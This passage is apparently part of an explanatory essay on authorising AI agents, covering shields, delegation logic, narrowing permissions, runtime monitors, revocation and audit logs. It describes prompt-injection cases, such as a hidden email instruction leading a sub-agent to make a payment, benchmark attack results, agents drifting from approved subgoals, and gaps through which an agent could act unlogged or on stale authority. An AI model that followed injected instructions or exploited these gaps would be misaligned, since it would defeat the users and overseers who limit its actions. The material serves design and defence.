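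No person acted as overseer in either experiment. In the tool-use tasks, the model in the human's role had an easier job than a person would, because the outcome was always safe when the agent asked and the model chose to oversee. The model had to detect that a step needed checking, but never had to judge the action correctly. It also had a lot of practice, since training usually took at least 100 rounds of 16 tasks, with about ten decisions per task, which comes to at least 16,000 or so decisions.

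### The cost of human attention

*The Oversight Game* warns in its plain-language summary that the human will stop giving useful responses if an AI asks too often. The game represents this only indirectly, through a fixed penalty for each question. The human corrects the agent equally well no matter how many questions it has already asked.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. A language model and a set of fixed rules score the risk of 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, and every action above a chosen score goes to the reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, she reaches the minimum at the 65th.

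| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer everything is less safe in all three cases, because harmless requests use up the attention she needs for dangerous ones. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The miss rates are high partly because the actions were chosen to be hard to classify.

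Fatigue of this kind would change the best policy in the Oversight Game. Each question would make the human more likely to make mistakes later in the day, so the agent should save its questions for larger risks. A designer could represent this by adding the number of recent requests to the state and making the human's correction less reliable as that number rises. She would then need to measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

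### Who lists the unsafe actions

To calculate the shared reward, someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state. This may be difficult even for people who know the work. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

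Omitting a risk from the list can make an agent less cautious about it than before. If the storage company lists changes to production but forgets other teams' folders, deleting such a folder carries no penalty, while asking about it carries a penalty of 0.1, so the best joint policy is never to ask about it. An agent that used to ask about these folders out of caution would learn to stop.

Overman and Bayati reply that a person can often check simple safety rules for a task she could not do herself. Their example is an amateur programmer who tells a coding assistant not to delete important files. She can state that rule easily, but applying it requires knowing which files are important, and in the storage example neither the agent nor its user knows that.

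The tool-use results are a better reply, because the models had no list of unsafe actions during the test and had to recognise risky steps from written descriptions. A designer might therefore need to label only the training tasks. However, the test scenarios came from the same benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions using the benchmark's notes on what could go wrong. For example, the description of the second smart-lock decision mentions that the user gave no end time, which the agent would have to notice for itself in ordinary use.

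A designer could also list unauthorised actions, but she would have to decide in advance what counts as authorised, and the human's answers during the task would not change that. If the agent asks about a listed action and the human checks it and lets it go ahead, both players still receive the penalty of 50, as they would if the agent had never asked. The human's approval could make the action permissible only if the state recorded the approval and the list depended on that record.

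## Permission as a constraint: permitted actions and delegated authority

A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty for unauthorised actions, but a constraint should hold however large the gain. A designer can impose one by limiting how often the agent takes unauthorised actions on average, or by removing those actions from its choices at every step.

### A price, an average and a ban

The standard model for a limit on the average is the constrained Markov decision process, an MDP with a second score. Each action has a cost C as well as a reward R, and the agent has to

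maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where d is the highest expected total cost the designer will accept. Yang and colleagues' limit on forbidden side effects works in a similar way.

Suppose on each of 100 nights the storage agent finds a folder that belongs to another team. Nobody needs these folders and nobody is awake to approve a deletion, so the only reason not to delete them is that the agent lacks permission. C is 1 for each unapproved deletion, d is 1, and there is no discounting. The space is worth 10 on most nights and 500 on a few. The table shows how many folders the agent deletes without approval.

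| Limit | One night worth 500 | Five nights worth 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 per deletion | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty of 600 per deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Expected total of at most 1 | 1 | 1 on average |
| Deletion removed from the choices | 0 | 0 |

The bound on expected cost limits the expected number of deletions, however much the agent would gain from them, but the agent can still delete on the nights when it gains most. The bound also doesn't control how the deletions are spread. If deletion is valuable on five nights, the agent can keep the expected number at one by deciding separately each night to delete with probability 1/5, or by deleting on all five nights with probability 1/5 and otherwise on none.

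This makes sense for a cost such as electricity, where only the total matters. It makes less sense for permission, because a team whose folder is deleted without its approval gains nothing from the agent's restraint towards other teams. Setting d to 0 rules out any policy that might make an unapproved deletion, but then an agent that can never be certain an approval is genuine cannot delete anything.

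*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a "shield", a separate program that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions at each step or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. With the list, the agent in effect faces a new MDP that contains only safe actions, so no reward can lead it to choose an unsafe one.

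A shield also has to account for later risks, so it allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment did. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

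Suppose the storage agent's run tonight writes to a disk that production also uses. If the agent starts the run without enough free space, it may later have to choose between deleting a folder without approval and letting production crash. A shield that forbids both would not let the agent start the run in that case.

Alshiekh and colleagues note that punishing an agent for proposing unsafe actions does not guarantee that it will learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. An evaluator should therefore test the agent and the shield together, since the agent might behave differently without the shield.

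The guarantee also depends on a model of the environment, which can be rough but must include everything that might happen. If an event contradicts the model, the published construction treats the agent as having already won and allows every action from then on. For example, if a shield for the storage agent assumed that only the agent can add files to the disk, it would stop restricting the agent once a person uploaded a file.

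### Actions that nobody has listed

Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to interfere as little as possible, so it permits whatever the safety rules don't rule out. A designer could instead forbid whatever nobody has expressly permitted. If A is everything the agent can do, F is the list of forbidden actions and P is the list of permitted ones, the two rules leave the agent with

A without F, or only the actions in both A and P

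The two rules differ on actions that appear on neither list. In the storage example, F contains changes to production, and P might include deleting the user's own temporary files. Deleting another team's folder is on neither list, so the agent may do it under the first rule but not under the second.

An incomplete list causes different mistakes depending on whether the agent is allowed to do anything that isn't forbidden or only what is explicitly permitted. Under the first rule, the agent might do something unauthorised that the designer forgot to forbid. Under the second, it can't finish legitimate work if she forgot to permit a necessary action, but the user will probably notice and can ask for permission. The second mistake is usually easier to undo, which favours the stricter rule when actions are irreversible.

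The stricter rule also works better when an agent gains new tools. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments. Under the permissive rule, it could use them immediately. Surapani and colleagues recommend that someone review the agent's permissions whenever its tools change.

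The main difficulty with the stricter rule is writing the list of permitted actions. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list every action an agent might need. They instead limit which resources the agent can reach, reusing the access rules a company already has for its staff.

### Deriving a permission

A permitted list can represent the difference between the two companies in the first section, since deleting the old folder would be on the list at one and not at the other. But somebody has to be entitled to put it there. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, provide a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request, including one made on someone else's behalf. The logic applies to any party that can make a request, whether a person or a program, and has two central expressions:

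- "A says s" means that party A has made the statement s, for example by sending a signed request;
- "A speaks for B" means that anything A says counts as said by B.

If A speaks for B and A says s, then B says s. Logics of this kind often add a handoff rule, under which A speaks for B if B says that A speaks for B. A party can therefore let others speak for it, but cannot use this rule to let them speak for anyone else.

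Suppose Olga manages the team that owns the old folder, and the server, following its access list, will delete the folder if Olga says so. Olga's agent has passed the job to a sub-agent. Let s be the request "delete the folder".

1. Olga says that the agent speaks for her.
2. The agent says that the sub-agent speaks for it.
3. The sub-agent says s.
4. The agent speaks for Olga (from 1, by the handoff rule).
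5. The sub-agent speaks for the agent (from 2, by the handoff rule).
6. The agent says s (from 3 and 5).
7. Olga says s (from 4 and 6).
8. The server grants the request (from 7 and the access list).

This derivation contains no probabilities or utilities, so the agent's certainty that nobody needs the folder doesn't affect the result. If Olga had never signed the delegation in step 1, the derivation would stop at step 6, and an evaluator could see which link was missing.

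The user who asked for more space can't take Olga's place unless the access list gives the user that power, because "the user says s" permits nothing by itself. The list gives the user that power at the first company but not at the second, so the same request and the same log lead to different answers. However, the logic takes the access list as given and cannot show that its author had the right to write it.

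"Speaks for" also grants too much authority. After step 5, the sub-agent could ask the server to delete everything Olga owns, and the request would count as hers. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, uses compound parties to represent someone acting in a role or under a delegation. A server can then list "the agent on behalf of Olga" separately from Olga and give it fewer permissions.

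### Why each link may only narrow authority

Let P₀ be the set of things Olga may do, G₁ what she grants the agent, and G₂ what the agent grants the sub-agent. The agent's authority P₁ and the sub-agent's authority P₂ are then

P₁ = P₀ ∩ G₁ and P₂ = P₁ ∩ G₂

where ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. Suppose Olga may read, move and delete her team's files, and she lets the agent read and move them. If the agent tries to give the sub-agent permission to read and delete, the sub-agent gets only permission to read.

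If a link could widen authority, the agent could get around Olga's restriction by creating a sub-agent with permission to delete and telling it to delete the files. Narrowing authority also limits the damage if an attacker takes over a sub-agent.

Narrowing does not help when an agent has authority from more than one source and uses the wrong one. Suppose the company lets the storage agent delete any folder on the server for routine maintenance. A user with no right to Olga's folder asks the agent to delete it. The agent sends the request under its maintenance permission, and the server accepts it. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who isn't entitled to the result.

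The server could prevent this by treating the request as coming from "the agent on behalf of the user" and allowing only actions that both are permitted to take. To do this, it needs the user's identity, which software outside the agent should supply because a confused agent may get it wrong.

Surapani and colleagues use an example to explain why language-model agents are particularly exposed. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to make a payment, which is called a prompt injection. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential and makes the payment, and the payment service cannot detect that the instruction came from an email.

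The payment would have failed if the read-only limit had still applied when the sub-agent took over the job. But if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, the sub-agent would have needed payment authority, and the hidden text could have contained instructions to send the money elsewhere.

Another approach gives each part of a system references only to the objects it needs, so it has no general credential to misuse. A sub-agent that summarises invoices would hold a reference to the inbox but not to the payment service. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

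### From a user's instruction to a grant

Many online services already use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give an application access to her data without sharing her password. A related standard, OpenID Connect, identifies the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) extends both with credentials and other information specific to agents. It also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

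The translation matters because ordinary OAuth permissions are coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which does not specify the task or the recipient. A more detailed rule would let the user see what she is about to authorise, but she would still have to notice any mistake in the translation.

Surapani and colleagues review 89 sources and propose seven requirements for authorising agents. They illustrate the requirements with a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A booking sub-agent with permission to spend up to $1,500 finds one for $847.

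| Requirement | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| Attribution to a verified chain | The payment service can verify the sub-agent and whom it acts for |
| Explicit delegation | The sub-agent's grant covers this booking |
| Narrowing at each link | The sub-agent can't spend more than $1,500 or choose another destination |
| Limits on combined use | Little risk, because there is only one payment |
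| Validity tied to the task | Authority to pay ends if the user cancels |
| Enforcement at each action | A separate control checks the amount, destination and card before payment |
| Tamper-resistant audit | The user can trace the charge back to her request |

The review then rates how well ten kinds of existing mechanism meet each requirement. Limits on combined use, which depend on what the agent has already done, were rated the least well met. Eight of the ten kinds did not address them, and the other two did so only partly. The ratings are judgements about the sources reviewed, and the two assessors initially disagreed on nine of the 70. The review also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

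Under the requirement for separate enforcement, an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" doesn't count as a control if it appears only in the agent's prompt. Such instructions can still help, as they did with Qu and colleagues' coding agent. But an agent can ignore its prompt, and hidden text in an email can override it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's restraint as a first filter and leave the final decision to software outside the model.

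### Tracing an agent's permission to a person

Ibrahim and Li represent people, agents and resources as points in a graph, with arrows for relationships such as "delegates to" and "may view". A delegation can be unrestricted, or it can depend on scope, conditions, time limits, how many times agents may pass it on, or agreement from several people. They prove that, if an agent may perform an action on a resource, there is some person for whom all of the following hold:

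- she may perform that action on that resource;
- a chain of valid delegations leads from her to the agent;
- the agent has an active session, meaning a period of work in a defined area, that covers the resource.

In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which uses one sub-agent to read documents and another to change code. If a document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading sub-agent cannot do so because it has authority only to read.

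The theorem alone does not guarantee this result. The second condition requires a chain of delegations but does not specify which actions they cover. If Alice may both read and edit a file, and the session covers it, a basic delegation gives the agent both permissions. Ibrahim and Li leave the designer to decide how scopes should narrow in each field, so a read-only grant needs an extra condition or a separate scope.

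The theorem also requires only that some suitable person exists, not that this person made the request. Suppose Olga and a user on another team have both delegated to the same storage agent, and its session covers the whole server. If the other user asks it to delete Olga's folder, all three conditions hold because of Olga's delegation. The theorem therefore does not rule out a confused deputy. A company could address this by giving the agent a separate identity for each person it serves, so that Olga's delegation would not apply to the other user's requests.

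Tracing permissions this way is fast enough for everyday use. Ibrahim and Li tested models of a document store and a workplace chat system, the larger of which had about 786,000 relationships. The median check took under 7 milliseconds in every test. In the largest test, adding the agent rules made the mean check time 2.2 times as long, because a few checks were much slower.

### What enforcement prevents and costs

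Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts a control between the agent and its tools. Each session begins with a signed grant

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When one party delegates to another, the new grant is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

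so permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate. If authority is missing or unclear, the control refuses the action. Software outside the model calculates each new grant, so the agent cannot widen its own.

Each party also has a budget for potential damage. The company gives every resource a score between 0 and 1, and a party can reach a resource only if the resource's score fits within the party's remaining budget. Suppose the agent may use temporary files, scored 0.1, and a team archive, scored 0.5. If its budget is 0.6 and it has used 0.2, it can still reach the temporary files but not the archive. A sub-agent inherits the 0.2 already used and can't have a larger budget, so it can't reach the archive either. Muruaga proves that the set of resources a party can reach never grows from one link in the delegation chain to the next. The set can stay the same size, however,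 so this guarantee offers little protection if the first grant was too broad.

In 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight links, the control gave the expected answer every time, allowing 23 and refusing 76. It took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of checks on an otherwise idle laptop processor.

Muruaga also tested the control on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to misdirect them. So that the test didn't rely on whether the model resisted the attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records such as calendar entries. These reductions came from comparing each action with a description of the task written before the session began. A separate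 rule against certain combinations of actions helped reduce data theft to 0% in all four areas.

Of the 609 attacks, 18 still succeeded. In 14 of those 18, the attacker's action was of a type the task required. For example, if a task required adding a calendar entry, the control could not tell the user's entry from the attacker's.

The control also prevented some legitimate work. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task.

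| Tasks | Without the control | Approval always refused | Approval always given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all 949 task-attack pairs, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when a simulated approver refused every request and by 8.6 when it approved every request. The drop despite full approval shows that the other rules also blocked useful actions, as expected from a control that refuses anything not explicitly permitted. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each area and corrected faults in them before the final runs, so a company using the control for new work might see larger drops in completion at first.

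The control did much less against attacks that needed only one permitted action. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks still succeeded. Stopping them would have required checking the details of each action, such as who receives a payment. Muruaga leaves that check to other systems.

Muruaga states the more general point that the model limits what authority an agent can use, and in what combinations, but does not determine whether a permitted action is the right one. The booking sub-agent could buy a $1,400 ticket instead of the $847 one and still be within its $1,500 limit. Likewise, Olga's delegation would remain valid even if there were a 90% chance that someone needs the folder. Deleting it would then be worth −179 on average, but the server would still grant the request.

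## Permission that depends on the record: audit history and revocation

Olga, who manages the team that owns the old folder, can take back her delegation. Suppose that on Monday she gives the storage agent permission to delete the folder, and on Tuesday she withdraws it. The folder, the free space and the chance that someone needs the folder are the same on both days, but the agent has permission only on Monday.

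An agent can also lack permission because Olga refused its request, or because she let it delete five folders and it has already done so. Another agent could face the same files with the same beliefs and still have her approval. A textbook MDP gives both agents the same choices because its states describe only the files.

Shared allowances are harder because no single agent's record shows all the spending. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they cost $105,000, and agents that see only their own spending may both go ahead. Sterling proposes a single program that approves or rejects every proposal based on the whole budget. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the allowance before each purchase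 so no other agent can use it.

### Adding the record to the state

A modeller can restore the Markov assumption by adding a summary of the record, m, to the state. After each event e, such as an action, an approval or a refusal, the summary becomes

m′ = f(m, e)

and the agent chooses from A(s, m), the actions permitted in state s given m. The next state then depends only on the pair (s, m) and the action. For the five-folder allowance, m is the number of folders the agent has deleted, and A(s, m) includes deletion only while m is below 5.

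The variable m has to keep whatever the permission rules refer to, whereas a POMDP's belief state needs only the information that helps predict the world and the reward.

Including the authorisation record in the model makes it much larger. If each of 20 folders can be undecided, approved, refused or revoked, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, for every arrangement of files. An agent that plans ahead may have to consider many of them, although a program that only checks the next action needs just 20 entries. The modeller also has to decide beforehand what to record. If the model records only whether Olga approved, and not when, it can't support a later rule that approvals expire after a day.

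The model now also needs a probability for each of Olga's decisions. This can create a bad incentive, because an agent that expects her to withdraw her approval tomorrow has a reason to delete the folder today. If she withdraws it by changing a setting on the server, the agent may not find out, and might act because it believes there is a 99% chance that it still has permission. It is safer for software outside the agent to hold m and check it before each action.

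### Security automata

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives a standard form for such a check. A security automaton consists of

- a set of states, Q;
- a set of starting states, Q₀;
- a set of inputs, I, which are the steps the monitored program might take;
- a transition function, δ, which gives the states that can follow each state and input.

The monitor updates the automaton's state at each step of the program and stops the program if the automaton has no next state for that step. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has a state for "no file read" and a state for "file read", with no transition for sending a message from "file read".

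The storage example needs four states. Suppose the server now keeps deleted files for a day, so that the agent can restore them.

| State | Ask Olga | Delete files | Restore files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Allowed | Stop | Stop |
| Approved | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refused | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Revoked | Stop | Stop | Allowed |

The automaton starts in Undecided. Olga's approval moves it to Approved from any state. Her refusal moves it from Undecided to Refused, and her withdrawal moves it from Approved to Revoked. The agent's own permitted actions leave the state unchanged. The run "ask, approve, delete" therefore completes, while "ask, approve, withdraw, delete" stops at the deletion, even though the files are the same in both runs just before that step.

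Undecided, Refused and Revoked could be a single state if the only rule were that deletion needs approval. Refused is separate so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a yes. If Olga wrongly approves 10% of requests for harmful deletions, and each answer is independent, the agent has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval in ten such requests. Revoked is separate so that the agent can put files back. For the five-folder allowance, the designer would replace Approved with five states, one for each number of deletions left.

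Schneider proves that a monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards can put it right. "Never delete without approval" is a safety property, but "carry out every approved deletion eventually" is not, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still comply. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the second rule a safety property, but the monitor can't make a slow agent meet the deadline by stopping it. Schneider therefore notes that such a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either.

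There is another reason a monitor can't exactly enforce rules about information leaks. Whether an agent's report reveals the contents of a private file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and one run can't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as sending nothing after opening the file.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. A monitor like this could hold back a deletion until Olga replies, or restore the files itself after she withdraws her approval.

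### Policies over execution paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, replace the automaton's yes or no with a score. Each policy j is a function

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ)

with a value between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the next step would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is the path of steps it has taken so far, and s* is the step it proposes. Σ holds facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened which data. An ordinary access list is a special case that ignores Pᵢ and Σ. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it can't block anything.

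One of their policies requires approval before external actions:

π = 1 if the agent is high-risk, s* is an external action and Pᵢ contains no human approval; otherwise π = 0

A high-risk agent would have to wait for somebody's approval before emailing a report outside the company. But as written, the policy accepts approval of anything. If a manager approves an email to a client at nine, the policy also permits an email to a newspaper at five. Withdrawing the approval makes no difference, because the approval remains in the path. A better version would check the latest decision about the particular email. Kaptein and colleagues note that most policies can use a small summary updated at each step, which could hold that decision.

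They combine the policies into one score for the step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

The combined score is the probability of at least one violation if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each give 5% produce a combined score of 40%, so together they might block a step that none would block alone, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. The organisation sets thresholds for allowing, pausing or blocking a step, and tries to get the most useful work done while keeping expected violations within a budget. Like the average limits in the previous section, this budget doesn't protect any particular person. The framework is conceptual, with no experiments, and nobody has yet checked the scores against actual violation rates.

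### Subgoals that an agent sets for itself

On a long task, an agent often splits the work into subgoals and replaces those that fail. Each step may be on the permitted list even though the plan has moved away from what the principal authorised.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that is diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent may select unreviewed code, record a review and send live traffic to the selected code, but live traffic must never reach unreviewed code. The run "select, review, send traffic" is therefore permitted. If the agent replaces its subgoal with "get the live site responding" and skips the review, sending traffic is no longer permitted. A list of permitted actions that ignores history can't distinguish the two runs, so it must either allow the violation or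 block the legitimate work.

Zhu and Wang require the agent to get each new subgoal authorised before it takes effect. The principal first approves a structured contract, which sets out the permitted sequences of actions, L, along with forbidden states, resources, obligations and a condition for success. For each subgoal, the agent submits K, the set of action sequences that the subgoal could lead to. If t is what the agent has done so far and Kₚ is what the parent goal still allows, the checker requires

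K ⊆ Kₚ ∩ t⁻¹L

where t⁻¹L contains every continuation that would keep the whole sequence within L. Once the agent has selected unreviewed code, "review, send traffic" is in t⁻¹L and "send traffic" is not. The subgoal must also stay within the parent's resources, keep its unmet obligations and lead to its condition for success. The agent's written explanation of the subgoal counts for nothing.

The checker allows the subgoal, denies it, or reports that it can't decide, in which case the subgoal is also blocked. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed, work stops until the checker authorises the plan again. A separate control checks each protected action just before it happens.

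The main theorem states that the agent's actions always remain within L, that no protected action leads to a forbidden state, and that no subgoal gains extra resources or drops an unmet obligation. It has eight assumptions:

- every protected action goes through the control;
- the action that the control checks is the one that takes place;
- the model covers all the relevant effects of each action;
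- K leaves out nothing that the subgoal could lead to;
- the checker applies the rules correctly;
- changes to policies and plans can't slip in between a check and the action;
- the original task starts within its own limits;
- there is one principal and one original task.

The assumption about effects is hard to meet. If nobody has recorded that clearing a cache also erases another team's files, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those files.

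Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one legitimate run and one that drifted from the task. Their method completed all 48 legitimate runs. The table shows how their method and simpler controls handled the runs that drifted.

| Control | Drifted runs stopped in time | Runs reaching a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Each step checked against its stated purpose | 9 | 33 |
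| Final state checked afterwards | 4 | 33 |
| Whole sequence checked | 37 | 0 |
| Full method | 48 | 0 |

The check on whole sequences let through 11 runs. Five widened the agent's resources, five relied on out-of-date authorisation, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. However, Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and the runs involved no language model. The results show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show how often real agents drift or whether a principal could write a good contract for ordinary work.

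### When a withdrawal takes effect

An agent may act long after it gets approval. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system approved the order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence about the agent leads to a lower trading limit and a new version, 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still place the order, while one that compares version numbers would reject it. Shajari has tested this only in a simulated trading system.

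A withdrawal of permission and a request can happen at almost the same time, however quickly a system checks. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this race unavoidable in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*. A service can still put the two in order by rechecking permission while it holds a lock on the resource. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested this arrangement. The lock prevents a withdrawal from taking effect between the check and the change, but it doesn't undo the change if Olga withdraws her approval a second too late.

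Withdrawing permission can prevent more or less of an action depending on how far the action has gone. Zhou and Zhang point out that nobody can take back information that a recipient already has. If the connection drops after an agent sends an order, the agent may be unable to determine whether the purchase went through. They recommend recording the request, the authorisation behind it and the fact that its outcome is unknown, so that later decisions can take into account that the purchase may have happened.

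A principal may still be legally bound by an agent's actions after withdrawing its authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound under common law to third parties who deal with it in good faith and haven't heard about the withdrawal. A company that cancels its purchasing agent's authority on Monday might therefore still owe a supplier for an order the agent places on Tuesday.

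An approval can outlast its purpose if nobody withdraws it. The storage agent needs space for tonight's run, but its credential may still work tomorrow. Bucci and colleagues call the use of such leftover authority "ghost execution". An expiry time limits how long this can continue, but if the run finishes early, the credential still works until it expires.

### Testing whether decisions control actions

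*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests two requirements. Once an action is refused, it must not happen, even if something later reverses it. After an approval, the agent must complete every approved action that is still possible and authorised, within a set number of turns. A useful test has to cover both requirements, because an agent can always meet the first by doing nothing and the second by doing everything.

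The researchers set up 100 decision points in simulated retail work, such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. Three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, ran each decision point twice from the same starting state, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked what had changed in the shop's records instead of relying on the models' reports.

The models took none of the 300 refused actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks. In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about another that already had approval. In another failure, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been reasonable.

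A further 3,300 episodes, 1,100 for each model, contained only approvals and compared five ways of presenting them. The models completed 3,232 and failed 68, of which GPT-6.1-Sol had 44, Claude Haiku 5.5 had 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had six. On 30 of the tasks, restating exactly what had been approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the improvement came from only three tasks and could be due to chance. Because these episodes contained no refusals, they add no evidence on whether the models stop when told to.

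Many more decisions went astray in the software around the models.

| Where | What the researchers tested | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework CrewAI | Resuming after a pause for approval | 336 of 672 approved actions never happened |
| Agent framework Google ADK | Two approvals sent in one reply | One of the two cancellations was lost in all three tasks, with every model |
| Agent framework Agno | Withdrawing approval for a bank transfer | The transfer went ahead in all four cases, with every model |
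| Public n8n workflows | Rejecting the proposed action | 4 of 59 workflows carried it out anyway |

CrewAI kept the approval on record but didn't put the approved step back on its schedule. In Agno, the withdrawal arrived as text, and the software acted on its stored approval before processing that text. The storage automaton was therefore still in the state Approved after Olga had withdrawn her approval. Agno also made transfers that somebody had approved on the condition that a reserve remained in the account, even though another payment had already used up the reserve.

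Three of the four faulty workflows never checked the reviewer's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its refusal path but recorded the item as "Approved". An evaluator who tested only whether the models respected refusals would have missed all these faults.

Deng and colleagues selected cases likely to reveal problems and repeated many of them, so the results don't estimate how common the faults are in ordinary use. All the actions took place in copies or simulated services.

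### Deciding now and explaining later

A control can use a record to determine what an agent may do now, and an investigator can use it to work out afterwards who was responsible. The control needs only the current summary. In the storage automaton, Approved is the same state whether Olga agreed at once or after two refusals. An investigator may want to know about those refusals, as well as who approved, what that person had seen and which rules were in force.

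Kaptein and colleagues would store the agent's details, its path, the shared facts, the proposed action, the score and the response at every step. Since their policies always give the same score for the same inputs, an auditor can recalculate each decision. Sterling's central program also records every proposal it rejects and the rule it would have broken, which could reveal an agent that kept proposing forbidden actions.

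A control should normally block an action that has no recorded approval. But an investigator who finds no record shouldn't assume that nobody approved the action, because the record may be lost.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) invent a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao and colleagues narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: in March, every external email with an attachment had prior approval that named its recipient and attachment. The evidence is three logs, one each from the agent, the server that issues approvals and the gateway that sends the mail.

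One email went to a press address. The agent's log records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the approval server's complete log for the period contains no approval for that email, so this email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour is missing, so the auditor can't tell whether it was approved. To support the claim, the auditor would need to account for every such email in March.

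### What a log cannot show

Many audit systems protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But failing to record an event causes no mismatch, so an untampered log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

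By contrast, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls its records "complete by construction", because the system produces one for every decision it makes. This completeness is narrower, since an agent that finds a route around the system leaves no decision to record. Bucci and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a log shows an authorised agent at work but not that it passed part of the job to another program.

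An auditor can look for missing events by comparing the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, as Zhao and colleagues do with the mail gateway. The gateway's log covers only emails that pass through it. If the agent could also send files through a website, the two logs might match and both omit a disclosure made that way.

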